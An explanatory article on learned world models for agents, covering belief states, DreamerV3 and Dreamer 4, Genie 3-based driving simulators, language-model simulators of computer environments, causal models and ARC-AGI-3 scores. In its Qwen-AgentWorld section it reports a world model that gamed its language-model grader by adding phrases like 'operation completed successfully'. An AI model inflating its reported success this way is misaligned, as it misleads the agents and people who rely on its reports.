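# Learned world models: how agents model their environment, and what happens when the model is wrong

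## What a world model is and how it can be wrong

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that predicts what the agent's actions will lead to. Given the current situation and a possible action, it estimates where things will be next, what the sensors will register, and often how much the agent will gain and whether anything will get damaged. Most current world models are neural networks trained on recorded experience. Robots use them to choose movements, and driving companies use them to rehearse traffic situations that rarely occur on real roads. An agent can learn from a predicted crash without having a real one. But an agent that relies on predictions will act on wrong ones as readily as on right ones.

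### A robot at a shiny floor

A hospital delivery robot is carrying medicine to a ward at the far end of a corridor. The floor ahead is shiny, and it may be wet or only polished. The robot can drive on at full speed, slow down, or take a longer route. The right choice depends on what would happen after each option.

The standard vocabulary comes from operations research, and most later work uses the definitions in Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. The *state* s is everything about the world that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position and speed, the water on the floor, and the nurse about to step out of a side room. An *action* a is something the robot can do. The *dynamics*, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. If the robot brakes on water, for example,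 it could stop at any of several points, each with its own probability. The *reward* R(s, a) is a number that scores the action in that state, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. The agent tries to find a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. This sum usually multiplies each reward by a factor between 0 and 1 for every step into the future, so that an endless sum stays finite.

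All this assumes the Markov property, that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Given the states, actions, dynamics and reward, an agent can compute the best behaviour. But Kaelbling and colleagues start from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". No hospital robot has such a model, so a learned one serves as a substitute.

### Acting on a summary of the past

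The robot does not see the state either. It receives an *observation* o, such as a camera image and the readings from its wheels. Water and polish may produce the same image. Researchers call this case partially observable. Describing it also requires the probability P(o | s′, a) of each observation o after action a has led to state s′.

An agent that reacts only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. It needs memory, and the exact form of that memory is a *belief state* b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

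b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief and the dynamics, the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a row of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. It starts with equal belief in the three ordinary cells, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief across the four cells is now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It moves east again, still sees no goal, and now assigns probability 0.736 to the last cell, although neither observation could distinguish that cell from the other ordinary ones.

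The exact calculation requires the true probabilities and a list of all states, and an agent in a real corridor has neither. Learned agents therefore keep a *latent state* z, a compact summary of past observations and actions, and update it at each step with a learned function. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes this internal state from the hidden state of the environment and treats the case where the two are the same as a simplifying assumption. The agent must also learn the other parts of the calculation from data. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) lists them as the transition, observation, reward and initial-state distributions.

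### The model as one joint prediction

For work on safety the most useful definition is a broad one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such models fail, describe an encoder that turns the history h into a latent state, z = e(h), and a predictor that gives a probability distribution over what follows an action:

p(z′, o′, r, c, d | z, a)

| Symbol | Meaning | At the shiny floor |
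|---|---|---|
| z′ | next latent state | the updated summary: position, speed, signs of water |
| o′ | next observation | the camera image and wheel readings after the move |
| r | reward | credit for medicine that arrives on time |
| c | safety cost | a charge for hitting a wall, a trolley or a person |
| d | termination | whether the run ends, by delivery or because the robot has tipped over |

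The model predicts these outcomes jointly because they are related. For example, a slide that reaches the nurse incurs the safety cost, ends the run and forfeits the reward, and separate predictions could miss that link. Not every model has all five parts, and some don't predict images.

*Facets* are the aspects of a situation that a model may cover. The table includes motion, reward, danger and the end of the task. Other facets are harder to write as a single symbol: hidden causes (a leaking pipe), task rules (no entry to the isolation ward) and other people's intentions (whether the nurse has seen the robot). A model can cover one facet very well while leaving out another entirely.

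Other work uses the term more loosely. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) divides the literature into work on internal representations of the world and work on predicting its future, and includes video generators among the models it surveys. Wang and colleagues do not count fluent generation as sufficient, because they require predictions to depend on actions and play a part in decisions. Their definition also distinguishes a world model, which predicts the consequences of an action in a given situation, from a policy, which chooses the action. A value function summarizes expected future reward as a number or a distribution, but does not provide a sequence of events that a planner could step through and vary. A simulator written from physical equations may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned model is reliable only as far as its data and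 ability to generalize allow.

### What a summary can leave out

A latent state is smaller than the history it summarizes, so it discards some information. An exact belief state, if computed correctly, keeps all the information in the history about the present state. A learned latent state is not guaranteed to do this, because training shapes it to keep whatever lowers the error on the training targets.

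Suppose engineers train the robot's encoder to predict reward alone, and the reward depends only on delivery time. In history A the robot passed a cleaner with a mop a minute ago, and in history B it passed nobody. Both histories end with the same image of a shiny floor, and a robot that slides here scrapes along the wall but still arrives on time. The expected reward is therefore equal in A and B for every action, so the encoder can merge the two, e(A) = e(B), without predicting reward any less accurately. The danger to anyone standing in the corridor differs between A and B, but every later component receives only z. Any function f that a planner applies gives f(e(A)) = f(e(B)), so the planner has to treat a mopped floor and a polished one alike.

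A summary e(h) suffices for reward if E[r | h, a] = E[r | e(h), a] at every step of the task. It suffices for safety if the same equation holds with c in place of r. Wang and colleagues distinguish task sufficiency from safety sufficiency in this way, and the first does not imply the second. Adding c to the training targets encourages the encoder to represent A and B differently if the data contain enough collisions or near misses for c to vary, but careful operators work hard to prevent those events.

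### Three uses of a model

An agent can *plan* with its model. At the shiny floor, the planner proposes full speed, slow speed and the detour, and the model computes a *rollout* for each, a sequence of predicted steps in which each prediction is the input to the next. The planner compares the results, and the robot moves. When it plans this way, the robot keeps using the model to make decisions for as long as it operates, and the planner's search determines which parts of the model affect those decisions.

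Engineers can also *train a policy* on rollouts of thousands of imagined crossings and install only the policy. The robot may then never consult the model again. Wang and colleagues point out that the policy can still retain the model's biases. If the model overestimates the grip of wet floors, the robot will cross them too fast in the hospital, and when it slides, there may be no prediction on board to compare with what happened.

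The remaining use is *testing*. A hospital might run a finished policy inside a world model and count the collisions before it lets the robot onto the ward. The model issues no actions here, but people rely on its results. These results are useful only if the model is sufficiently independent of the policy under test and covers the conditions on the ward. If both were trained on the same recordings of dry floors, the robot may well pass the test even if it would collide with things on a wet floor.

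### Where the idea came from

The idea of a world model predates the machines that could implement it. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by imitating outside events, much as Kelvin's tide predictor imitates the sea with pulleys and levers. An organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose.

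Working programs based on this idea appeared in 1990. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* trained a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory, to predict an agent's next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that reported how well the agent was doing. One of its pole-balancing systems predicted four kinds of pain separately, two for hitting the ends of the track and two for a falling pole, an early example of predicting danger separately. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) improved plans by passing them through a chain of learned models. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes Dyna, which learned a one-step model of the world and mixed real with hypothetical experience. In a maze of 6 by 9 cells, with 100 hypothetical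 steps for each real one, the program had generally found the best route by its fourth trip. The current wave of research began with *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which compressed images into short codes, predicted the next code as a probability distribution, and trained one controller entirely inside the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes that work as a revival, with new tools, of a line of research that was then 28 years old.

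### Why a prediction comes out wrong

Craik observed that a working model differs from the thing it imitates and so must break down somewhere. How to fix a model depends on why it breaks down.

The simplest cause is *too little data*. The robot has crossed dry floors ten thousand times and wet ones three times. More wet crossings would correct the model, but the agent's own behaviour can prevent them. Schmidhuber used the term deadlock for the case where the controller settles on one action because of an imperfect model's predictions, so the model never learns what the alternatives would do. A robot that predicts an accident on every shiny floor always takes the detour, so it never learns that most of those floors are shiny because they are polished.

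A model can also become wrong because the *environment changes*. If the hospital switches to a new floor wax, the old recordings no longer describe the floor accurately, however many there are. Sutton tested this kind of change in his mazes. After 1,000 steps he blocked the short path and opened a longer one. One version of Dyna earned almost nothing from then on, while two others found the longer path after about 800 steps. In another maze he opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the familiar route intact. Only the version with a bonus for long-untried actions found the shortcut. A new shortcut is harder to detect than a blocked path because every prediction along the usual route remains correct. The bonus slightly lowered the rate of reward for as long as the maze stayed the same.

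*Misspecification* is harder to fix. No setting of the model's parameters matches reality, so more data of the same kind cannot remove the error. The opposite assumption, that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers, is called *realizability*. Suppose the designers gave the model no way to represent water, so that it predicts stopping distance from speed alone. At a certain speed the robot stops in 0.4 metres on a dry floor and in 1.4 metres on a wet one, and one floor in ten is wet. Training that minimizes squared error leads the model to predict the average, 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.5 metres, which is 10 centimetres too long on dry floors and 90 centimetres too short on wet ones. A million more crossings would only bring the prediction closer to 0.5 metres. A model that predicts a whole distribution does somewhat better, since it can learn that one stop in ten is long, but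 it still gives the same odds of a long stop on a wet floor as on a dry one.

That leaves *chance*. Two crossings of the same puddle at the same speed can end differently because of grit under a wheel. If the model predicted a one-in-three chance of a slide and the robot slides, that doesn't show the model was wrong, because it takes many crossings to check such an estimate.

Researchers call this last kind of uncertainty *aleatoric*. It comes from chance in the environment, and more data does not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. Suppose the robot has slid once in three wet crossings, so it estimates the chance of sliding at one third. After 1,000 slides in 3,000 crossings, the estimate is still one third and the next crossing is just as hard to predict. But the estimate is more reliable, because its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n),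 has fallen from about 0.27 to below 0.01. The distinction matters in practice because the robot can reduce epistemic uncertainty, for example by touching the brakes early to feel how the floor responds, whereas it can only leave a margin for aleatoric uncertainty.

The two labels depend on what the model can represent. A model that doesn't represent water treats a long slide on a wet floor as chance, even though a mop bucket by the wall would have shown that the floor was wet. Similarly, after the wax changes, ten thousand old crossings still give a tiny standard error around an outdated estimate. Low epistemic uncertainty is good evidence that the model has had enough data of the kind it was trained on, but weak evidence that the model is right.

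A collision can also have causes other than a failed prediction. Wang and colleagues separate errors in the latent state (the robot lost track of the puddle), errors in the dynamics or the uncertainty (it misjudged the slide), and errors in the objective (which did not penalize hitting trolleys). They also list planning that favors predictions the data do not support, and faults in execution or later updates, such as brakes that respond late. All of these can lead to the same collision, but retraining the dynamics would fix only the second kind.

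## How dynamics, reward and termination are learned in one model

In many current agents, one network learns to predict the dynamics, the reward and the end of the task together, from the same latent state. One example is DreamerV3, the third version of Google DeepMind's Dreamer agent, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025). It learns a world model from recordings of its own experience and trains its policy on rollouts from that model. The information such a model keeps depends largely on its training targets, which differ between designs.

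### One training step

DreamerV3's world model is a *recurrent state-space model*. In the formulas below, hₜ stands for the network's recurrent memory, a list of numbers, and no longer for the full history. A set of discrete codes, zₜ, describes the present moment. Together they form the latent state. The model has six parts:

- Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Dynamics predictor: p(zₜ | hₜ)
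- Encoder: q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)
- Decoder: p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Reward predictor: p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Continuation predictor: p(dₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The sequence model is a deterministic function, and the other five parts are probability distributions. The flag dₜ is 1 if the run ends at this step and 0 if it continues.

Suppose the model is training on a recording of the hospital robot braking on the shiny floor and sliding a little. The sequence model combines the previous latent state with the braking action to update the memory. The dynamics predictor uses only the memory to give a probability for each possible new code. The encoder then processes the new camera image and computes codes that take it into account. The decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, and the last two parts predict the reward and whether the run ends. The recorded image, reward and end flag are the targets for these outputs.

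The dynamics predictor learns to predict the codes that the encoder is about to compute, because a rollout has no camera images to encode and the predictor has to replace the encoder there.

### What each term of the loss does

Training adjusts the network to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. At each step DreamerV3 adds up three terms:

loss = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

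The prediction loss covers everything that the recording can check directly:

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(dₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Each part is zero if the model gave probability 1 to what happened, and it grows as that probability falls. If the robot tipped over, ending the run, and the model had given the run a 1% probability of ending then, the last part adds 4.6.

The other two terms compare the dynamics predictor's guess with the encoder's codes. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL[q ‖ p] = Σ q ln(q/p), which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart:

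L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ))])

The symbol sg means "stop-gradient", so training treats whatever is inside it as fixed. L_dyn therefore trains the predictor to match the encoder's codes, while L_rep trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. L_rep has only a tenth of the weight of L_dyn, which is a sensible choice for safety because an encoder can always make its codes more predictable by leaving out whatever is hard to predict, such as a wet floor.

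In the extreme case, the codes would be trivial to predict and contain nothing about the image. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues clip both terms at 1 nat (the unit of information based on the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits), so that below this value they are constant and don't affect training. Suppose the model predicts everything at the shiny floor perfectly except whether it is wet, to which it gives even odds. If the encoder is certain after processing the image, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so neither term pushes the encoder to drop the distinction or the predictor to improve on even odds. If the predictor had given "wet" only 10% and the floor was wet, the divergence would be 2.3 nats and training would correct the prediction. This example is idealized, because real images contain many details that count toward the same 1 nat.

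The scale of numerical sensor readings varies widely between tasks, so the model predicts them in a compressed form, symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1). This lets the same training settings work for very different tasks, but an error of a given size counts for less when the reading is large. Predicting 500 when a force sensor measures 1,000 gives about the same compressed error as predicting 1 when the true value is 0.

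The image is the most important training target. *MuDreamer* (2024), which removes image reconstruction from Dreamer, explains that the reconstruction loss forces all information about the observations through the model's hidden state. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent state, and found that DreamerV3 depends mostly on reconstruction. Reconstruction helps the latent state keep visible information that the reward doesn't depend on. However, a small puddle covers few pixels, so leaving it out of the reconstruction adds little to the loss.

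A mop that the robot passed a minute ago is not in the current image, so only the model's memory can preserve information about it. The model is trained to keep that information only if it helps predict something later. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that the recurrent state-space model may lack long-term memory. DreamerV3 also has no output for safety cost. Harm affects its training targets if it lowers the reward, ends the run or appears in the observations, but only the reward can mark it as harm.

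### Training a policy on rollouts

Two more networks learn from the model. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from a given latent state.

Each rollout starts from the latent state of a recorded moment. The actor picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, and the dynamics predictor supplies the codes that the encoder would otherwise have computed. The model then predicts the reward and whether the run ends. This repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps, without producing any images. The agent then works backwards through the rollout to compute a return for each step:

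Rₜ = rₜ + γ(1 − dₜ)((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

At the horizon, the return is the critic's estimate v. The factor γ, set to 0.997, discounts later reward, and λ sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets relative to the critic's estimate. Training makes actions more likely if their return exceeds the critic's estimate. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor from settling on one action too early.

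The end flag has a large effect because dₜ = 1 removes all later rewards. If the model fails to predict that the run ends when the robot tips over, the imagined robot still collects its delivery credit after falling. When the rewards ahead are negative, a correct prediction can make falling attractive. For example, if continuing would bring −5 and ending the run brings 0, falling over scores better. Predicting termination correctly doesn't prevent this unless the reward also penalizes the fall.

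Sixteen steps is short for a discount factor of 0.997. If reward arrived at a constant rate, less than 5% of the discounted total would fall within those steps, because 0.997¹⁶ is about 0.95. The critic estimates the rest, and it too learns mainly from rollouts. Hafner and colleagues also train it on recorded sequences, with a weight of 0.3, which helps where rewards are hard to predict.

After training, the actor chooses each action directly from the latent state, without imagining and comparing possible futures. The agent still needs the encoder and the memory.

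### What DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 achieved

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. On 57 Atari games, it outperformed MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, using a fraction of the computation. The best-known result is from the video game Minecraft, where finding a diamond requires obtaining a sequence of 12 items and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 started without human examples and found diamonds in all ten training runs within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time.

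In a news story reprinted by Scientific American (2025), Harvard computer scientist Keyon Vafa called the results "fantastic" for a notoriously hard problem. But finding a diamond in every training run is a weaker result than finding one in every game, and *TransDreamerV3* describes the agent's success as occasional. The Minecraft version also included ready-made crafting commands and faster block breaking.

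A hospital cannot let a robot practise for 100 days by bumping into things. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, address this with Dreamer 4, which learns only from existing recordings, in this case 2,541 hours of human Minecraft play. It replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Training has three phases:

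1. One network learns to compress video frames, and another learns to predict the compressed frames from past frames and actions. It starts from noise and removes it in four passes per frame.
2. The model gains outputs for the policy and the reward, trained on recordings labelled with 20 tasks.
3. The policy improves on rollouts, while the transformer stays fixed.

In Dreamer 4, the frame predictions cannot use information about the current task, so the predicted future depends on the actions and not on the agent's goal. The policy and reward training uses extra examples of success, but the dynamics train only on a uniform sample of all recordings. Otherwise, the model could learn that attempts usually succeed. The return formula contains a flag for the end of the run, but the paper's main text does not describe a network that learns to predict it.

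In 1,000 test games of 60 minutes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time, compared with 11% for the iron pickaxe by an agent built on the vision-language model Gemma 3. Dreamer 4 completed the full task, finding diamonds, in about seven games (0.7%). Learning from rollouts clearly helped, but the agent is still far from reliable at the full task.

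A human playing inside Dreamer 4's world model completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures that nobody had built. Inventory items sometimes changed on their own in Dreamer 4. Its context also covers only 9.6 seconds, so a robot with such a model would lose track of the cleaner's mop about ten seconds after it left the camera's view, unless the scene still contained some trace of it.

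### Models that keep only what planning needs

Some designers drop the decoder because most pixels don't matter for the decision. Wang and colleagues call the resulting models value-equivalent or task-oriented. MuZero (2019) learns a latent state from which it predicts reward, future value and good moves. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of moves. MuZero never reconstructs the board or the screen. TD-MPC2 applies a similar idea to robot control. It plans a short way ahead in latent space and adds an estimate of the value beyond that point. In the *Nature* comparison, DreamerV3 matched TD-MPC2 when both received direct readings from a simulated robot's body and outperformed it when they received images.

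Such a model can fail to represent any danger that doesn't affect its reward and value targets. The encoder that merged a mopped floor with a polished one failed in the same way, but here the design makes the failure more likely. Engineers can avoid it by including the damage in the reward, but only if they anticipate that damage. Without a decoder, they also can't inspect a predicted image to see whether the nurse is still in it.

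Another limitation of TD-MPC2 is that its learned dynamics are deterministic, so it predicts a single next state for each latent state and action. If one floor in ten is wet and the latent state does not encode whether the current floor is wet, rollouts cannot show a short stop in nine cases and a long slide in the tenth. The value estimate may include the average effect of sliding on reward, but the planner has no separate prediction of the slide to plan around.

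### Predicting representations instead of images

*Joint-embedding predictive architectures*, which Yann LeCun proposed, keep a broad training target but predict an abstract representation of what comes next instead of reconstructing every pixel. According to the survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, this is meant to avoid modelling unpredictable noise. V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta released in 2025, follows this design.

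When the model also receives actions, the simplest version of the loss is the distance ‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖, where g is the predictor and zₜ₊₁ is the encoder's output for the next observation. This loss doesn't compare pixels, so the encoder can ignore flickering lamps and moving leaves. But the loss can also be zero if the encoder produces the same output for every image, so designers need other ways to keep information in the representation. DreamerV3 is less prone to this problem because its decoder needs that information to reconstruct the image.

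Noise and danger can look alike in the training data, which is a safety problem. The glint of a thin film of water changes with every camera angle and is almost as hard to predict as a reflection on a polished floor. An encoder can satisfy the loss by ignoring both, but its representation then no longer distinguishes a slippery floor from a safe one. The loss also contains neither reward nor termination, so designers have to add them or give the planner a target representation to reach. Either way, the planner can use only what the encoder has kept.

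### Video that responds to actions

Interactive video models, by contrast, generate the images themselves. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces a scene that changes as the user moves through it. The scenes vary widely, but the model accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button. Hafner and colleagues, who work at the same company, therefore could not include it in their Minecraft comparison. They also write that models of this kind struggle with the precise physics of objects. This is an informed opinion, since they did not test Genie 3 and were presenting a rival design.

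In February 2026 the self-driving company Waymo adopted the Waymo World Model, which is based on Genie 3, to simulate situations that its cars rarely or never meet, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The model generates both video and lidar data (laser distance measurements). Engineers can control the car's actions and the layout of the scene, and can change conditions such as the weather with written instructions. They can also turn dashcam recordings into simulations.

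A driving simulator can generate snow that looks right in both video and lidar while the simulated car brakes as if the road were dry. Wang and colleagues point out that a plausible image can still contain errors in causes or physics. These errors are hardest to check in the cases that make the simulator valuable, because no car has recorded the same event for comparison. Images alone also carry no reward or safety cost, so a separate signal is needed to determine whether a near miss counts as a failure.

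### Text models that predict what a computer will return

An agent that works on a computer types commands and reads the terminal's output, so its environment is largely text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains why language models suit this kind of environment. They learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In a transcript of actions and responses, predicting the response to an action is world modelling and predicting the next action is policy learning, so the same training method can do both.

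Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how well this works. They used GPT-4o to collect 70,000 action sequences in a simulated online shop (WebShop) and 40,000 in each of a household simulation (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld) and a text adventure (TextWorld). They then trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the next response and whether the task was complete.

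| Environment | Exact next-step predictions (Qwen / Llama) | Consistency ratio (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% / 99.7% | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% / 98.6% | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% / 70.5% | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| WebShop | 79.1% / 77.2% | 0.67 / 0.76 |

The researchers calculated the consistency ratio by letting an agent solve tasks inside the world model and then repeating the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the repeated actions by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without this training predicted 77% of the ALFWorld steps exactly after three examples.

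The TextWorld accuracy looks worse than it is, because a prediction counted as wrong if it described the right situation in different words. The high consistency ratio suggests that this happened often. The models also received a full description of the starting state in ALFWorld and SciWorld but not in TextWorld, so the scores are not directly comparable. WebShop is a more serious case, because a model cannot know which products a search will return. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* reports that WebShop consistency rose to nearly 100% when the simulation started from real observations.

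The averages also obscure a worrying case in TextWorld. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 100% of tasks inside the Qwen world model, but only 69% of those action sequences worked when the researchers repeated them in the real game. The world model had wrongly marked the other 31% as successful. The success signal is also too crude to distinguish an unfinished task from a ruined one, because it is 1 for a completed task and 0 for everything else.

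*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, extends the approach to seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search, software projects and Android phones. The team trained two models on more than 10 million recorded interactions. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model has to infer that the data will exceed the available memory and predict the resulting error message. On the team's own benchmark of 2,170 predictions, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. That lead is too small to mean much, especially since another language model assigned the scores. The comparison with the same model without world-model training, which scored 54.7, is more informative. Web search was the hardest area, with a best score of 37.8, and factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities rated.

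Agents can still benefit from imperfect simulation. After training in 4,000 simulated environments, a smaller Qwen model improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test of everyday computer tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. In a search task, training with a simulator designed to make the task difficult led to a score of 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for training with a live search engine.

Some of the data filtering in *Qwen-AgentWorld* could remove facts that matter for safety. For phones, websites and desktops, *Qwen-AgentWorld* deleted steps in which an action had no visible effect, usually because the system was slow. It also excluded recordings disrupted by failures such as web errors. Deleting the steps with no visible effect makes sense, since a model trained on them may learn to copy the previous screen whatever the agent does. But an agent that practises only where every click works can't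 learn that a payment may have gone through even though the screen hasn't changed, and it might pay twice.

The training signal caused a different problem. A language model scored the predictions, and the world model learned to raise its score by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully". A false report of success is about the worst mistake such a model can make, because the agent then has no reason to check. The team added automatic correctness checks for part of the data, used exact matching where only one answer is possible, and separated the prediction more strictly from the surrounding text.

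The contents of files the agent did not create are harder to predict. No simulator could have that information, so the benchmark only requires the prediction to be plausible. A model can therefore predict harmless contents for a folder that actually holds the only backup and lose no points. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training in simulation works less well without a detailed description of the starting state.

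*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (October 2026) addresses these gaps more directly. Its language model keeps an explicit record of the current state and a memory of what the session has already revealed, and consults both before predicting a response. Its instructions require it to reproduce the real environment's errors and failures, and to record any content it has to make up as uncertain. If an agent receives that uncertainty note with the prediction, it could treat the folder's predicted contents as a guess and check the real folder before deleting anything.

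## Adding causes, task rules and other people to the model

A model trained to predict the next observation learns which events occur together in its recordings. That is often enough for the hospital robot to drive down a familiar corridor, but the robot may also have to predict what happens when somebody changes something, work out what counts as a finished delivery, and judge whether the nurse in the side room is about to step out.

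### Seeing a warning sign and removing it

Suppose cleaners mop the corridor before one crossing in five. They put up a warning sign for 90% of those crossings, and a forgotten sign is still standing for 5% of the others. The robot slides on half of its crossings when the floor is mopped and on 2% when it is not. In the recordings it therefore slides on 41% of crossings with a sign and on 3% of crossings without one. The sign predicts sliding well but has no effect on it, because mopping causes both. Statisticians call a common cause like mopping a *confounder*.

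If the robot is given an arm, it can fold up the sign. A planner that treats the correlation as causal will calculate that doing this cuts the risk from 41% to 3%, but the risk is still 41% because the floor is as wet as before.

Causal models keep the two cases apart with different notation. P(slide | sign) is the probability of a slide when the robot sees a sign, and P(slide | do(sign)) is the probability when someone puts a sign there regardless of the floor. To calculate the latter, one drops the factor that describes how signs normally get there and keeps the rest, with m for whether the floor is mopped:

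P(slide | do(sign)) = Σₘ P(m) P(slide | m) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.116

The result for do(no sign) is the same, so placing signs at random changes nothing. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes association and intervention as two levels of a hierarchy proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The level above them covers counterfactual questions, such as whether the robot that slid yesterday would have stayed upright at half the speed.

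Although a world model takes actions as inputs, it can still get causes wrong when someone else chose the actions in its recordings. If cleaners remove wet-floor signs once the floor has dried, a model trained on videos of cleaners will learn that dry floors follow the removal of signs. An agent that learns from its own actions has less of this problem, because it chose them using only information that it also recorded.

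### What robust behaviour implies

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that under certain conditions, an agent with low *regret* under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is the amount by which an agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible.

The theorem describes the environment as a set of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. A shift is an intervention that changes a variable without regard to the others, such as drying the floor, moving an object by a metre or covering a sensor. The main assumptions are:

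- The decision affects the utility directly, and not by changing the environment.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, so there is something to adapt to.
- The agent has low regret under all such shifts and all random mixtures of them, and it knows which shift has occurred.

If the agent's decisions are optimal, they determine the complete causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence utility, including variables the agent never observes. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, a negligible share of the possible ones. If the agent has some regret, weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph, and the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret when it is small. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

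The proof recovers the probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose driving slowly is better by 8 points on a wet floor and driving fast is better by 2 points on a dry one. An outsider wants to know p, the probability that mopping leaves the floor wet according to the agent's knowledge. The outsider tells the agent that someone has dried the floor with probability q and otherwise mopped it. Slow driving then has an expected advantage of

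(1 − q)(8p − 2(1 − p)) − 2q = 10p(1 − q) − 2

which is zero at p = 0.2/(1 − q). If the agent switches from slow to fast at q = 0.6, then p must be 0.5. The agent has revealed a causal probability although it only ever chose a speed. Richens and Everitt also tried their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each, to measure how errors in the recovered model depend on regret.

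Assuming that the agent is told which shift has occurred makes the theorem more general, because an agent that copes without this information could also cope with it by ignoring it. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so making good decisions from the first day requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

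The other assumptions limit the result more. No real agent handles every possible shift. A robot's steering and braking change its environment, so the theorem does not strictly cover these actions, although Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals. The theorem also does not show that training will produce a causal model. If the data don't determine which of two variables causes the other, no training method can guarantee robustness to changes in either. Ten thousand more recordings of signs and slides may not help the robot, but having someone move the signs at random for a few days would.

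### Working out the rules and the goal

Richens and Everitt assume the utility function is known. In an unfamiliar job, an agent may have to find out what counts as success while still learning how its environment works. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark for this, using turn-based games with no instructions or stated objective. The agent has to explore, build a model that predicts the effects of its moves, infer the goal from sparse signs of success, and then plan.

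An agent can model the physics perfectly and still be wrong about the goal. Suppose the robot infers that medicine must reach the ward door quickly, when the actual rule is that a nurse must sign for it. The robot predicts every movement correctly but leaves the medicine unattended in the corridor. A wrong model of people's preferences can do similar damage even when the formal rules are clear.

People can solve all of the games, but the best frontier model scored only 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. ARC Prize published a second score of 99.9% on the same day. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only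 the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

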